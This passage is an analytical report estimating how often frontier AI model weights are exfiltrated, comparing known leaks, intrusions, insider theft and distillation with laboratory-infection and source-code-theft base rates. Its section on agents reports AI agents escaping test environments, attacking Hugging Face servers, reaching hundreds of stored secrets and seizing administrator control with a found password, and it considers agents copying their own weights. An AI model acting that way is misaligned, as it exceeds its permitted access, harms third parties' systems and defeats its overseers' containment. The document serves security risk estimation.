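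A quantised copy still runs, usually with a small loss of quality, so miqu was usable. It was also non-public and got out without permission. It is excluded only because Mistral isn't one of the five companies. To include it, an analyst would have to add the operating years of Mistral and every other company of similar standing to the denominator, whether or not those companies had a leak.

In both cases, the weights apparently got out through people outside the company who had received them from the developer. No one is known to have broken into Meta or Mistral. The leaks are more like a laboratory mishandling a shipment than a burglary, so they provide little evidence about how well a developer can protect weights it never sends to anyone. Most frontier developers now try not to send their weights to anyone, though some do place their models on other companies' cloud services.

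### Intrusions and insiders

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. *The New York Times* reported the breach in July 2024 and said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The breach therefore counts as an intrusion but not a theft of weights, comparable to a laboratory spill that infects nobody.

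The delay in disclosing the intrusion is more informative than the intrusion itself. OpenAI's executives told their staff in April 2023 but not the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also didn't inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion from a newspaper more than a year later.

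A similar intrusion at Anthropic came to light much faster because the intruders were red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. *AI #192*, an October 2026 newsletter by the commentator thezvi, reports that they got into Slack, the company's workplace messaging service, by exploiting flaws in third-party software. A developer wouldn't keep weights in either messaging system, but an intruder could use one to learn who has access to the weights or to impersonate a colleague.

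Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips, data centres and software on which Google trains and runs its models. According to prosecutors, he copied material he already had access to into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He did this between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was involved with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

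The files Ding took are not known to have included weights, so the case doesn't count. He was an insider who got confidential files out of one of the five for about a year, but they were small text documents. His method, pasting text into a notes application, would not have worked for a modern model with a hundred gigabytes of weights. A developer may therefore be better protected against losing weights than against losing documents, so Ding's success isn't good evidence that an employee could have taken Gemini.

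### Distillation

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, so that the student learns to reproduce many of the teacher's abilities. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains that the practice is tolerated for smaller, less advanced systems but breaks the AI companies' terms of use when someone replicates a leading model without permission. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all been accused of this.

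Anthropic described one of the campaigns as covert and "industrial-scale", according to the Florida radio station WDBO. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of Chinese AI's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

An estimator should leave distillation out of the count, because a distiller only sends questions to the developer's service and keeps the replies, so the weights never move. The model trained on those replies has different weights and perhaps a different architecture, and it may be weaker than the original. The developer can also interrupt distillation by closing accounts, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information to help them detect it.

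This exclusion is easy to forget because distillation is also called theft. A bill before the House of Representatives that would punish distillation is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, called the practice theft of intellectual property. A news search for stolen AI models turns up mostly reports of distillation. Counting each accused company as one theft from the five developers would give at least three events, while the stricter definition gives none.

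A politician concerned with American competitiveness may reasonably care about both distillation and exfiltration, since each gives a rival some of what the developer paid for. But distillation depends on how many people can query a model and how closely the developer watches them, while exfiltration depends on who can access the model's files. The pathogen record covers material getting out of a guarded room, so it has some bearing on exfiltration and almost none on distillation.

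### Agents that acted outside their tests

According to *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and OpenAI disclosed a few days later that its own models were responsible. The models were running as *agents*, meaning they could take actions on computers as well as answer questions.

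Hiscott and Hendrycks headlined their account "Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic". In biosafety, an escape means that the organism itself has left the laboratory. Here the agents' commands reached other companies' computers, but the weights could have stayed on OpenAI's servers throughout, because an agent can attack a remote machine without being copied to it. No loss of the weights is known.

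The closest the incident came to a weight loss was inside OpenAI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and also penetrated OpenAI's own systems, where they accessed hundreds of stored secrets. Such secrets are usually passwords and access keys. If one of these secrets had opened the storage that holds the weights, the agents would have reached the second stage of a weight loss, and any copy they sent out would count the same as one stolen by a human. Nothing public indicates that this happened.

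Anthropic disclosed comparable failures in its IPO documents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of its models escaped their testing environments and entered real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. Alper reported that Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour in their agents. Four of the five developers have therefore had agents act outside their bounds, but none is known to have lost weights as a result.

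The Anthropic models in these incidents had internet access because someone had set up the test wrongly, much as staff at American laboratories sent out dangerous samples they believed were harmless. Counting such events would give a high rate of containment failures at AI developers. That rate would be equivalent to the American release rate, and would be no better than it as a guide to how often weights are exfiltrated.

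### Claims and breaches since October 2026

Anthropic also disclosed in its IPO documents that it had delayed pre-training (the first and longest phase of training) of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights. A company might do that after a theft or a near miss, or because a review had found a weakness. NDTV reports no theft, so the delay doesn't count as an event. Anthropic warns in the same documents that state-backed hackers, pressured employees or job applicants with false identities might get at its models, but these warnings don't count as events either. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an IPO specialist at the University of Florida, as saying that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

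Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, had two breaches in October. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, says that in the first, hackers used the company's internal credentials to enter customers' accounts and reach payment information, datasets and some partially created AI models. In the second, on 24 October, someone broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' servers and gained access to tens of thousands of files. Fireworks isn't one of the five developers, and a customer's unfinished model is unlikely to be a frontier model. But the breaches show how weights can be at risk when a developer has another company run its model and that company's servers are hosted by a third.

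The most serious claim is also the least reliable. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claims to be publishing a copy of an unfinished Anthropic model, taken near the end of pre-training. The user says the model has about 14 trillion parameters, stored in 772 files totaling 7.72 terabytes.

The evidence offered for this is weak. The uploader argues that the codename numbat appeared in source code, leaked in March 2026, for an Anthropic programming tool, but anyone can use a name once it is public. The uploader also points out that the files are consistent with one another in size and format, but a forger could achieve this by filling files of the right shape with meaningless numbers. The list of contents includes only the first of the 772 files, about 0.1% of the data, and the uploader promises that the rest will follow. The uploader declines to explain how the copy was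 obtained.

Genuine leaks have been easy to confirm. People who downloaded LLaMA and miqu could run them within days, and Mensch acknowledged that miqu was Mistral's. A complete set of numbat files that produced good text would be strong evidence, and so would an admission by Anthropic. Until either appears, the upload shouldn't count. Testing the upload is also risky, because the page includes code from an anonymous source, and a fake leak would be a good way to infect researchers' computers.

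### What the developers have been asked

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of the five developers around the end of September 2026. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights illegally, and for details of their defences. He argued that a hostile group with an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity, and that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing them. The companies did not immediately respond to Alper's requests for comment, and no answers to the letters appear to be public.

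Khanna asked about attempts, whereas the count here is of losses. Full answers would therefore provide data on the stages before a loss, where the AI record is nearly empty and the laboratory record is rich. If the five had seen 200 attempts, of which ten reached the storage that holds the weights and none produced a copy, an estimator would know far more than from a count of zero losses alone. American regulators have had similar figures for pathogens since 2004.

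Senators Banks and Grassley had already asked nine companies in April whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats they detect, according to the Office of Senator Banks. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose cyber incidents that matter to investors, generally within four business days of deciding that an incident does. Meta and Google's parent company are both listed, so a theft from either Meta or Google would now be harder to keep quiet than OpenAI's intrusion was in 2023. But each company decides whether an incident matters to investors, and it can disclose only incidents it has noticed.

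Alper's statement that few thefts of weights are known fits the record of two clear leaks of complete weights in four years, one of them from outside the five. But it covers only what has become public. The intrusion at OpenAI took over a year to come to light, and according to the indictment, Google noticed Ding's uploads only in December 2023, some 19 months after he began. If a theft of weights took as long to surface, one in the summer of 2026 might not be known until late 2027. Thefts in the last year of the illustrative case are therefore less likely to be known yet than thefts in the first three.

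### Zero or one

The count for the five developers is one if LLaMA was a frontier model and its spread counts as exfiltration, and zero otherwise. The case for exfiltration is fairly good, because Meta restricted access to the weights and people spread them against its wishes. The case for calling LLaMA a frontier model is weaker, given how soon GPT-4 publicly overtook it and how freely Meta released the next version. If numbat is genuine and complete, it would add one to either count.

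The count should be zero if the goal is to estimate the chance that a thief takes a closely guarded model, since LLaMA was never closely guarded. If the estimate covers any loss of control, including by a careless outside recipient, there is reason to use one. The count would be zero under either definition if the four years began in April 2023, because LLaMA would fall outside them. With only 20 developer-years, a single event changes the rate a great deal, so the estimator has to run the later calculations with both zero and one.

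## Whether laboratories and AI developers belong in one reference class

AI developers have had at most one disputable loss in 20 developer-years, which is too little data to give a reliable rate. Any estimate therefore has to use a rate from somewhere else. Pathogen laboratories are one possible source, but there are others, and their rates differ widely.

### One case, many classes

The Victorian logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen come to harm by living in Madeira, but that nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption. He belongs to both groups, and their frequencies support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

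An organisation can be grouped with others in several ways, and each group has a different rate of loss. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. OpenAI, for example, is an organisation that holds something dangerous, but it is also a large software company, an owner of trade secrets and a likely target for foreign intelligence services.

Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrow classes contain few cases, as the dispute over the Rotterdam laboratory shows. The laboratories most like Fouchier's are those that study influenza transmission, and he reported that a decade of such studies had produced no recorded infections. If 14 laboratories had done this work for the whole decade, the 95% upper limit on the infection rate would be 3 in 140 laboratory-years, or 2.1% a year (own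 arithmetic). That is about ten times the 0.2% he was objecting to. The narrow class fits his laboratory better, but it contains too little data to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in fifty.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every major interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem. Treating a probability as a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid it, because the estimator still has to decide which frequencies should shape that belief. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) identifies this as the real obstacle to giving a probability for an individual case. Hájek's remedy was to treat all probabilities as conditional. The chance of a loss given that a developer resembles a pathogen laboratory and the chance given that it resembles a software company are then separate quantities.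 Stating the condition makes an estimate clearer, but doesn't settle which estimate a government or a company should act on.

According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone making many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for an individual case. Predicting weight theft or leaks at five developers is much closer to the individual case.

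### Why borrow a frequency at all

The main argument for borrowing laboratory escape rates comes from research on planning. *Planning for the planning fallacy* traces it to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in 1979 described how people underestimate the time and cost of their own projects. Planners tend to take an *inside view*, predicting the outcome from the details of their own project, rather than an *outside view*, which starts from what happened to similar projects.

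*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) presented a method based on this idea, called reference class forecasting, which the American Planning Association had endorsed the year before. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had earlier found that rail projects cost about 45% more than forecast on average. A planner who expects a new line to cost £1 billion would therefore start from about £1.45 billion, whatever the engineers believe about that line.

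The same reasoning applies to security. Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years came from an inside view, as would a developer's estimate based on its own safeguards. The security team knows those safeguards well but may not anticipate how they will fail. A frequency taken from past laboratory escapes includes failures that nobody foresaw, if they happened often enough to be in the record.

But Flyvbjerg based his railway forecasts on other railways. Applying a rate of infection to the theft of computer files is more like forecasting the cost of a railway from the cost of software. In *The outside view*, Collins cites a study of private equity decisions by Dan Lovallo and colleagues in which an outside view did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. Applied to AI, the laboratory rate looks more like one of those analogies. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference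 class forecasting*, see open questions about the method's validity and limits even in project planning. The planning research is a good reason to use a frequency from some set of past cases, but it doesn't favour laboratories as the source.

### Accidents and thieves

The most serious objection to using the laboratory rate is that laboratory infections are mostly accidents, whereas a thief looks for the weakest site. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the five developers has a 10% chance in any year of having a gap through which its weights could leave, and a gap leads to an accidental loss 2% of the time. The accident rate is then 0.2% per developer-year, the same as the laboratory figure, and the chance of at least one accidental loss among the five in a year is 1%. A thief who could check all five and use any gap would have a 41% chance of success (1 − 0.9^5).

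The best reply is that thieves need security gaps, many of which people create by mistake. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) describes a worldwide investigation in which avoidable human error accounted for nearly 70% of the known causes. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) argues that such errors cast doubt on the claim that state-of-the-art laboratory design will prevent releases. Employees of AI developers presumably also make mistakes that thieves can exploit.

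The 70% figure for human error covers only cases with a known cause. Lipsitch and Inglesby quote a review of biosafety evidence which found that most laboratory-acquired infections had no assignable direct cause. If fewer than half have a known cause, and 70% of those are human error, then investigators have established human error in under 35% of the total (own arithmetic, combining two different sets of cases). Human error may well explain many of the rest, but nobody can check how many involved mistakes that an AI developer could also make.

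Even if the reply is right, the 0.2% in the invented example is the chance of a gap multiplied by the chance that an accident follows. Someone estimating the probability of theft needs the chance of a gap by itself, and the laboratory rate doesn't separate the two.

Laboratories also offer little evidence about thieves. The select agent reports already discussed contain no thefts, and Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* starts from the rarity of biological attacks. The best-known American case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. If so, an insider misused material he worked with, and this is only one case. Few people have any use for a stolen pathogen, whereas a stolen model could save a competitor the cost of training its own. Thieves probably try harder to get weights,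 so even a perfectly measured rate of pathogen theft might be too low for AI.

### Pathogens can infect, but stored weights do nothing

The laboratory escape rate depends heavily on how easily organisms infect the people who handle them, and stored files have no equivalent property. A microbiologist can inhale *Brucella* while working competently at a bench, whereas an engineer can load a model onto a server repeatedly without accidentally taking a copy home.

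The analogy fits running models better than stored ones. If an agent like those that broke into Hugging Face ever copied its own weights to an outside machine, the event would resemble an infected worker leaving the building more than a burglary. But this doesn't justify using the laboratory escape rate. How often agents copy themselves would depend on their training and the permissions developers give them, and there is no reason to expect that rate to be close to the rate of *Brucella* infections.

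### Losses that nobody notices

An infected laboratory worker often falls ill, and a doctor may identify the cause. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice. An estimator might therefore expect the public record to miss more weight exfiltrations than laboratory infections.

Laboratory records also miss many incidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby say that many high-containment laboratories don't routinely test workers' blood for signs of past infection, and that reporting systems are inadequate where they exist at all. Chatham House reports that many countries have no reporting requirements. Sharma et al. write in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response* that the true historical rate of biosafety and biosecurity incidents is unknown. A mild infection may leave no trace that anyone looks for. Computers have an advantage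 here because they can log a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes, though this helps only if somebody reads the log.

Both records are therefore incomplete, and the estimator has to correct for each separately. Suppose that half of laboratory infections are recorded, so the true rate is 0.4%. Suppose also that exfiltration is equally common but that only a quarter of cases become publicly known. In the illustrative case, the chance of at least one exfiltration would be 7.7%, and the chance that the public would know of one would be 2.0% (own arithmetic with invented detection probabilities). Using the recorded laboratory rate of 0.2% without correction gives 3.9%, which matches neither figure. It would be the correct chance of a publicly known exfiltration only if the detection probability were the same in both fields.

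### An average that may fit nobody

Fouchier objected that each biosafety laboratory is unique, and that virologists and bacteriologists work differently. If those differences matter within biology, the difference between a laboratory and a software company must matter more. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015), Klotz compared Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory with the rate from the CDC figures, which is 2,000 times higher. Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to a laboratory's own safeguards. Fouchier called that adjustment the key challenge in the debate.

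Klotz had no such basis, but Fouchier's own adjustments relied partly on assumed factors. For AI developers, even the direction of the adjustment is unclear, and an estimator could argue for a rate above or below 0.2% with about equal confidence. American laboratories need federal approval to hold select agents, and the CDC inspected Fouchier's laboratory every three years even though it was in the Netherlands. American AI developers need no licence to hold frontier weights, but the largest of them can spend far more on security than a university can.

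An average escape rate can work well for a group of sites even if it is wrong for every site in the group. Suppose a tenth of laboratories had a rate of 2% a year and the rest had no risk, so that the average was 0.2%. Five laboratories picked at random and observed for four years would have a 3.8% chance of at least one escape, compared with 3.9% if all five had the average rate (own arithmetic).

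Applying the laboratory escape rate to the five frontier developers assumes that they resemble a random draw from the class. They don't, because they are unusually rich and attractive to thieves, and the regulations that apply to laboratories don't cover them. This problem would remain even if every laboratory had the same escape rate.

### Using the rate for accidents only

A more modest proposal is to apply the laboratory rate only to accidental losses, such as misconfigured storage or a file that someone releases by mistake. The total rate is then a sum:

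rate of exfiltration = rate of accidental loss + rate of theft

If 0.2% is the right rate for accidents, 3.9% is the chance of an accidental loss alone, and theft has to be added. With an invented theft rate of 1% per developer-year, the total rate would be 1.2% and the chance of at least one event would be 21% (own arithmetic). Accidents would then make up only one-sixth of the expected events, so a more accurate laboratory rate would hardly change the answer.

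In September 2023 the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft researchers, while sharing open-source image-recognition models, had accidentally published a link to an entire storage account. The link exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The private data is not known to have included a frontier model, but the same mistake with a different account could expose one. Even then, the weights would leak only if somebody found the link and downloaded them. That person may be a thief, so the line between accident and theft isn't always clear.

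The laboratory rate is also poorly suited to this narrower use. The accidents most like a mistaken release of weights are the three CDC incidents in which staff sent out the wrong material. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that potentially serious exposures like those CDC reported that year would have counted towards the infection rate only if they led to a confirmed infection. The 0.2% rate therefore leaves out most of the mistakes an AI developer could make and includes infections that have no counterpart in computing.

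The general finding that trained people make mistakes under strict procedures may also apply to AI developers. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, whom Lipsitch and Inglesby quote, wrote that even the most experienced workers sometimes cut corners. That supports an accident rate above zero and is evidence against a developer's claim of one in a million. Until there is a better figure, 0.2% is a tolerable placeholder for accidental loss if the estimator allows at least a factor of ten in either direction. That margin is a judgement, since nobody has measured how well the laboratory rate applies to AI.

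### A test on the Soviet weapons programme

We can test whether a laboratory rate holds in a different setting if the outcome there is partly known. Carl Shulman did this in *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release* (2020) by applying American infection rates to the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Shulman started from reports that Biopreparat, the programme's main organisation, employed over 30,000 people, about 10,000 of them scientists. More staff worked in the military and elsewhere. Counting 50,000 staff for 20 years gives a million person-years, and counting only the scientists gives 200,000. He multiplied both by the NIAID rate of about 1% per full-time worker-year and got 2,000 to 10,000 infections.

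Shulman compared the predicted rate with accidents described in *Biohazard*, the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former senior Biopreparat official who had moved to the United States. Alibek described 20 scientists infected with glanders, a researcher who died after injecting Marburg virus into his own thumb, and periods with one or two accidents a week, though it is unclear what he counted as an accident. At Sverdlovsk, an anthrax leak killed more than 60 people because nobody had replaced a filter. Shulman judged the list consistent with the predicted rate but warned that the book may be unreliable.

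The deaths allow a slightly stricter check. Alibek thought that accidents had killed dozens of the programme's staff, perhaps over 100. Shulman cites a 1976 review of 3,921 laboratory infections, of which 4.2% were fatal. At that proportion, Shulman's prediction implies between 84 and 420 deaths, and Alibek's figure is near the bottom of that range. The other American rate fits Alibek's account much less well. At four infections per 70,000 person-years, the whole Soviet programme would have had between 11 and 57 infections and at most two or three deaths (own arithmetic). Alibek's 20 glanders cases alone exceed the low end of that infection range.

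The NIAID rate therefore roughly passes the test, and the rate per approved person appears to fail it. Neither result is strong. Soviet safety standards may have been worse than American ones, as Shulman notes, so the rate per approved person could be correct for the United States and still fail for the Soviet Union. The range also covers a factor of five because nobody knows which employees to count.

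The test also compares fairly similar cases. Both sides were laboratories, the event was infection and the organisms overlapped. A rate from Maryland that holds in Sverdlovsk could still be wrong for a data centre, where theft or leakage of model weights happens differently from infection.

### The missing pandemics

Another way to test a rate is to check whether its expected consequences have occurred. Besides their estimate per laboratory, Lipsitch and Inglesby used the NIAID figures to estimate a pandemic risk of 0.05% to 0.6% for each full-time worker-year of research on new, transmissible influenza viruses. If 10,000 people did such work full time, that would imply 5 to 60 laboratory pandemics a year, far more than the world has seen.

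But the estimate applies only to the small number of people who work on making influenza viruses more transmissible. If 14 laboratories each had ten full-time workers, the number who had access to Fouchier's laboratory, they would total 140 worker-years annually. The expected number of pandemics over a decade would then be between 0.7 and 8.4, and the chance of seeing none would be 50% at the lower end and 0.02% at the upper end (own arithmetic). No influenza pandemic has begun since 2009. That is consistent with the lower end, but the upper end looks far too high if that many people did the work full time. If they spent only a tenth of their hours on these experiments, even the upper end would be plausible.

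The Soviet programme caused no pandemic for a different reason. Shulman found that it worked overwhelmingly with organisms that couldn't cause one, and that a vaccine existed for smallpox, the main exception. Thousands of infections could therefore occur without a pandemic. The absence of an outcome is evidence against an estimated rate only if that rate would have produced the outcome.

*Forecasting accidentally caused pandemics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a constant risk for each unit of risky research. It estimates that such research was growing by 2.5% a year, based on laboratory accidents, new BSL-4 laboratories and virology papers. Given one accidental pandemic by 1977, the model puts the chance of two or more by now above 90%. The author counts one or two ever, depending on the disputed origin of COVID-19, and concludes that the model probably overestimates the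 current risk because biosafety has improved since the 1970s.

Part of the error may have a simpler explanation. A record that stops in 1977 ends just after its only event, which makes the rate look high. The same bias can affect AI estimates, since people tend to look for a base rate soon after a leak has made the news.

The test also rules out applying the NIAID laboratory rate of 1% a year to each access holder. At that rate, the illustrative case, which assumes 1,000 access holders per developer, would have 200 expected exfiltrations. Even if each had a very low chance of detection, 200 exfiltrations would be unlikely to produce only one disputable case.

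### Other classes an estimator could use

Three other kinds of theft resemble the theft of model weights more closely than a laboratory infection does. A reference class is useful for estimating a rate only if someone can count both the events and the opportunities for them.

| Class | How the loss happens | Known events | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 infections, US, 2004–2010 | Accident | 4 | 2,044 laboratory-years |
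| Source code taken from five large technology firms, 2010–2024 | Intruders and insiders | At least 4 partial copies, no known complete copy | 75 company-years |
| Prosecuted trade-secret theft | Mostly insiders | Many, but only those that reached court | Unknown number of firms with secrets |
| Espionage against nuclear weapons programmes | Insiders working for a state | At least 4 spies at Los Alamos in the 1940s | Countable in principle, but many thefts may remain secret |

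Source code, like model weights, is digital material that a company wants to keep private and that a thief can copy without removing the original. The denominator for a theft rate is easy to construct, because an estimator can fix a list of companies before looking for thefts. For example, Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft over 15 years make 75 company-years.

The count of four covers well-known cases, dated by the year they became public, and is certainly incomplete. Google disclosed in January 2010 that intruders had stolen intellectual property, and *The New York Times* later reported that this included code for Google's password system. In 2018 somebody published part of the iPhone's start-up software. Microsoft said in 2021 that the SolarWinds intruders had downloaded some of its code, and in 2022 a group called Lapsus$ published more Microsoft code. Including Twitch, an Amazon-owned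 video service whose code leaked in 2021, would raise the count to five.

Four events in 75 company-years give a rate of 5.3% a year, about 27 times the laboratory rate. In the illustrative case, this raises the chance of at least one event from 3.9% to 66% (own arithmetic). The rate is probably too high for weights, because thousands of engineers may need to read source code, its files are small compared with weights, and a thief can profit from a fragment. None of the four cases is known to have involved all of a company's code. If only complete copies count, the number of events is zero and the 95% upper limit is 3 in 75, or 4% a year. Even so, the class includes adversaries and two of the five AI developers, Google and Meta, so it is a better basis than laboratories for the theft part of the estimate.

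Prosecutions for trade-secret theft don't provide such a rate. Almost every company has trade secrets, and nobody knows how many have something worth stealing. A case reaches court only if the company notices the theft, reports it and persuades prosecutors to act. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that such theft can happen at a frontier developer, but dividing the number of such convictions by the number of American companies would produce a tiny and meaningless rate. The cases are more useful for learning how insiders take files and how long they go unnoticed.

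Nuclear espionage is the closest match on motive, because states sought a rival's most valuable technical secrets and recruited people who already had access. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer all passed information to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design, so the Soviet Union got roughly the equivalent of a usable copy of a model's weights.

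Ten states are generally believed to have built nuclear weapons, so an estimator could add up the years each programme operated. Counting the leaks is harder, because some become public only decades later. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but the public learned about Hall only in the 1990s and about Seborer in 2019, more than 70 years after he worked at Los Alamos. Governments may never disclose other losses. Using only the Manhattan Project, which historians have studied closely because of its spies, would overstate the rate for the same reason that stopping the pandemic record in 1977 does.

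Of the four classes in the table, only laboratory infections and source code theft therefore have both a usable denominator and a reasonably public count of events. The laboratory count is more systematic because the law requires reports, while the source code count depends on what companies disclosed or thieves published. Source code theft happens in ways more like weight exfiltration. An estimator could use laboratory infections for the accident rate and source code cases for the theft rate, with the borrowing weight reflecting doubts about the laboratory evidence. Adding the two rates gives 5.5% per developer-year, of which theft makes up more than nine-tenths (own arithmetic).

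## Choosing the exposure unit

The laboratory rate of 0.2% a year and the source-code rate of 5.3% a year are both per organisation. Multiplying either by 20 developer-years ignores how many people at each developer can copy the weights. Counting those people, the hours they work, or the copies of the weights instead can change the estimate greatly.

### Two tests for a unit

Doubling the number of exposure units should roughly double the expected number of events. Kilometres driven are a good unit for car crashes, for example, because a car that goes twice as far has about twice as many chances to crash. The unit must also be countable at both laboratories and AI developers.

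The doubling test matters most when AI developers and laboratories differ in how many people have access at each site. If an AI developer had about as many people with access to its weights as a laboratory has approved workers, a rate per site and a rate per person would give nearly the same answer. Five exposure units are plausible enough to test.

| Unit | Failure it tracks | What outsiders can count in 2026 | How it misleads |
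|---|---|---|---|
| Site (a laboratory or a developer) | Weak policies, or one badly protected store | Developers | Treats 50 access holders like 1,000 |
| Access holder | Theft by an insider, or with an insider's login | Rough estimates only | Includes people who can't take a full copy |
| Hour of access | Slips made while working | Nothing published | A thief may need only one session |
| Stored copy | A forgotten or badly guarded copy | Some of the cloud services that host a model | One login may open many copies |
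| Model held for a year | How much a break-in can yield | Products on sale | Two products can share the same weights |

### One year, three answers

The illustrative case covers one year and five developers, each with an assumed 1,000 access holders, or 5,000 people in total. The three laboratory rates described earlier give very different results for this case (own arithmetic).

| Laboratory rate | Exposure in one year | Expected exfiltrations | Chance of at least one |
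|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% per laboratory-year | 5 developers | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5.7 per 100,000 approved person-years | 5,000 access holders | 0.29 | 25% |
| About 1% per full-time worker-year | 5,000 access holders | 47 | Practically 100% |

The public record rules out the figure of 47. The gap between 1% and 25% is harder to dismiss because both figures come from the same four infections.

### Why counting people turns 1% into 25%

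Dividing the 70,000 approved person-years by the 2,044 laboratory-years gives an average of 34 approved people per laboratory. Counting by people therefore makes a developer with 1,000 access holders equivalent to 29 laboratories, and the five developers equivalent to 146. This difference accounts for the whole gap between the per-person and per-laboratory estimates.

People would be the right exposure unit if a site with 68 approved people had twice as many infections as a site with 34. Outsiders can't check this because CDC's published figures don't break infections down by site size. Comparing years doesn't help either, because sites averaged 38 people in 2023 and 39 in 2024. With so little variation, the rate per site and the rate per person would rise and fall together, whether the hazard depended on the number of sites or the number of people.

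Part of the risk probably depends on the site and part on the number of people. A badly configured store can expose the weights even if few people use it, while a larger staff is more likely to include a thief. Suppose that half of the 0.2% comes from the site and half grows with headcount. A developer with 1,000 access holders then has an annual rate of 0.1% for the site plus 29 times 0.1% for the people, or about 3%. The chance of at least one exfiltration among the five in a year is 14%.

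If only a tenth of the laboratory risk grows with headcount, the chance of theft or a leak is still 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for sites alone (own arithmetic). With 1,000 people at each developer, even a small risk per person adds up to more than the risk from sites.

The number of sites is also debatable. RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the publicly available service, and copies run on another organisation's premises. Treating each setting as a laboratory would give 25 sites instead of five and raise the estimate from 1% to about 5%. But the laboratory rate is per organisation, so counting each developer as one site is the closer match.

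### How many people can reach the weights

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption, and published estimates run from about 50 to about 3,000. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that hundreds of people have access to the weights even at the most careful companies, and that this is far too many. But Nevo accepted that these people need some kind of access for their work, since model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers (who study how a model works internally) all use the weights.

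The answer depends heavily on the definition of access. Anthropic's security standard for its strongest models doesn't cover "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report defines these as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

In a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version of the same rule, Habryka said that he and others had taken it to cover 50 to 100 people. He estimated that a broader reading, which included staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's Claude models, would cover 2,000 to 3,000. An Anthropic employee replied that Anthropic would have more insiders than its partners, and doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Neither gave a company count.

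The rate per approved person gives these results for five developers in one year (own arithmetic):

| Access holders per developer | Basis | Chance of at least one exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Low end of Habryka's narrow reading | 1.4% |
| 300 | One reading of Nevo's "hundreds" | 8% |
| 1,000 | Assumption in the illustrative case | 25% |
| 3,000 | High end of Habryka's broad reading | 58% |

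Many more people can query a model than can reach its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's document, describes roughly 50,000 workers at outside vendors who had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. Counting these workers as access holders would give almost three expected exfiltrations a year at Anthropic alone (own arithmetic).

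These workers would also have had trouble reconstructing the weights from the answers. Nevo estimated that a typical ChatGPT response contains thousands of bits. At 5,000 bits each, the 133 million exchanges would have produced about 670 billion bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion (own arithmetic).

Nevo warned against relying too much on this kind of argument, because a compressed or partial model needs fewer bits. Researchers, including some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had already recovered one layer of OpenAI's models by querying them. He knew of no case of anyone extracting a whole frontier model this way.

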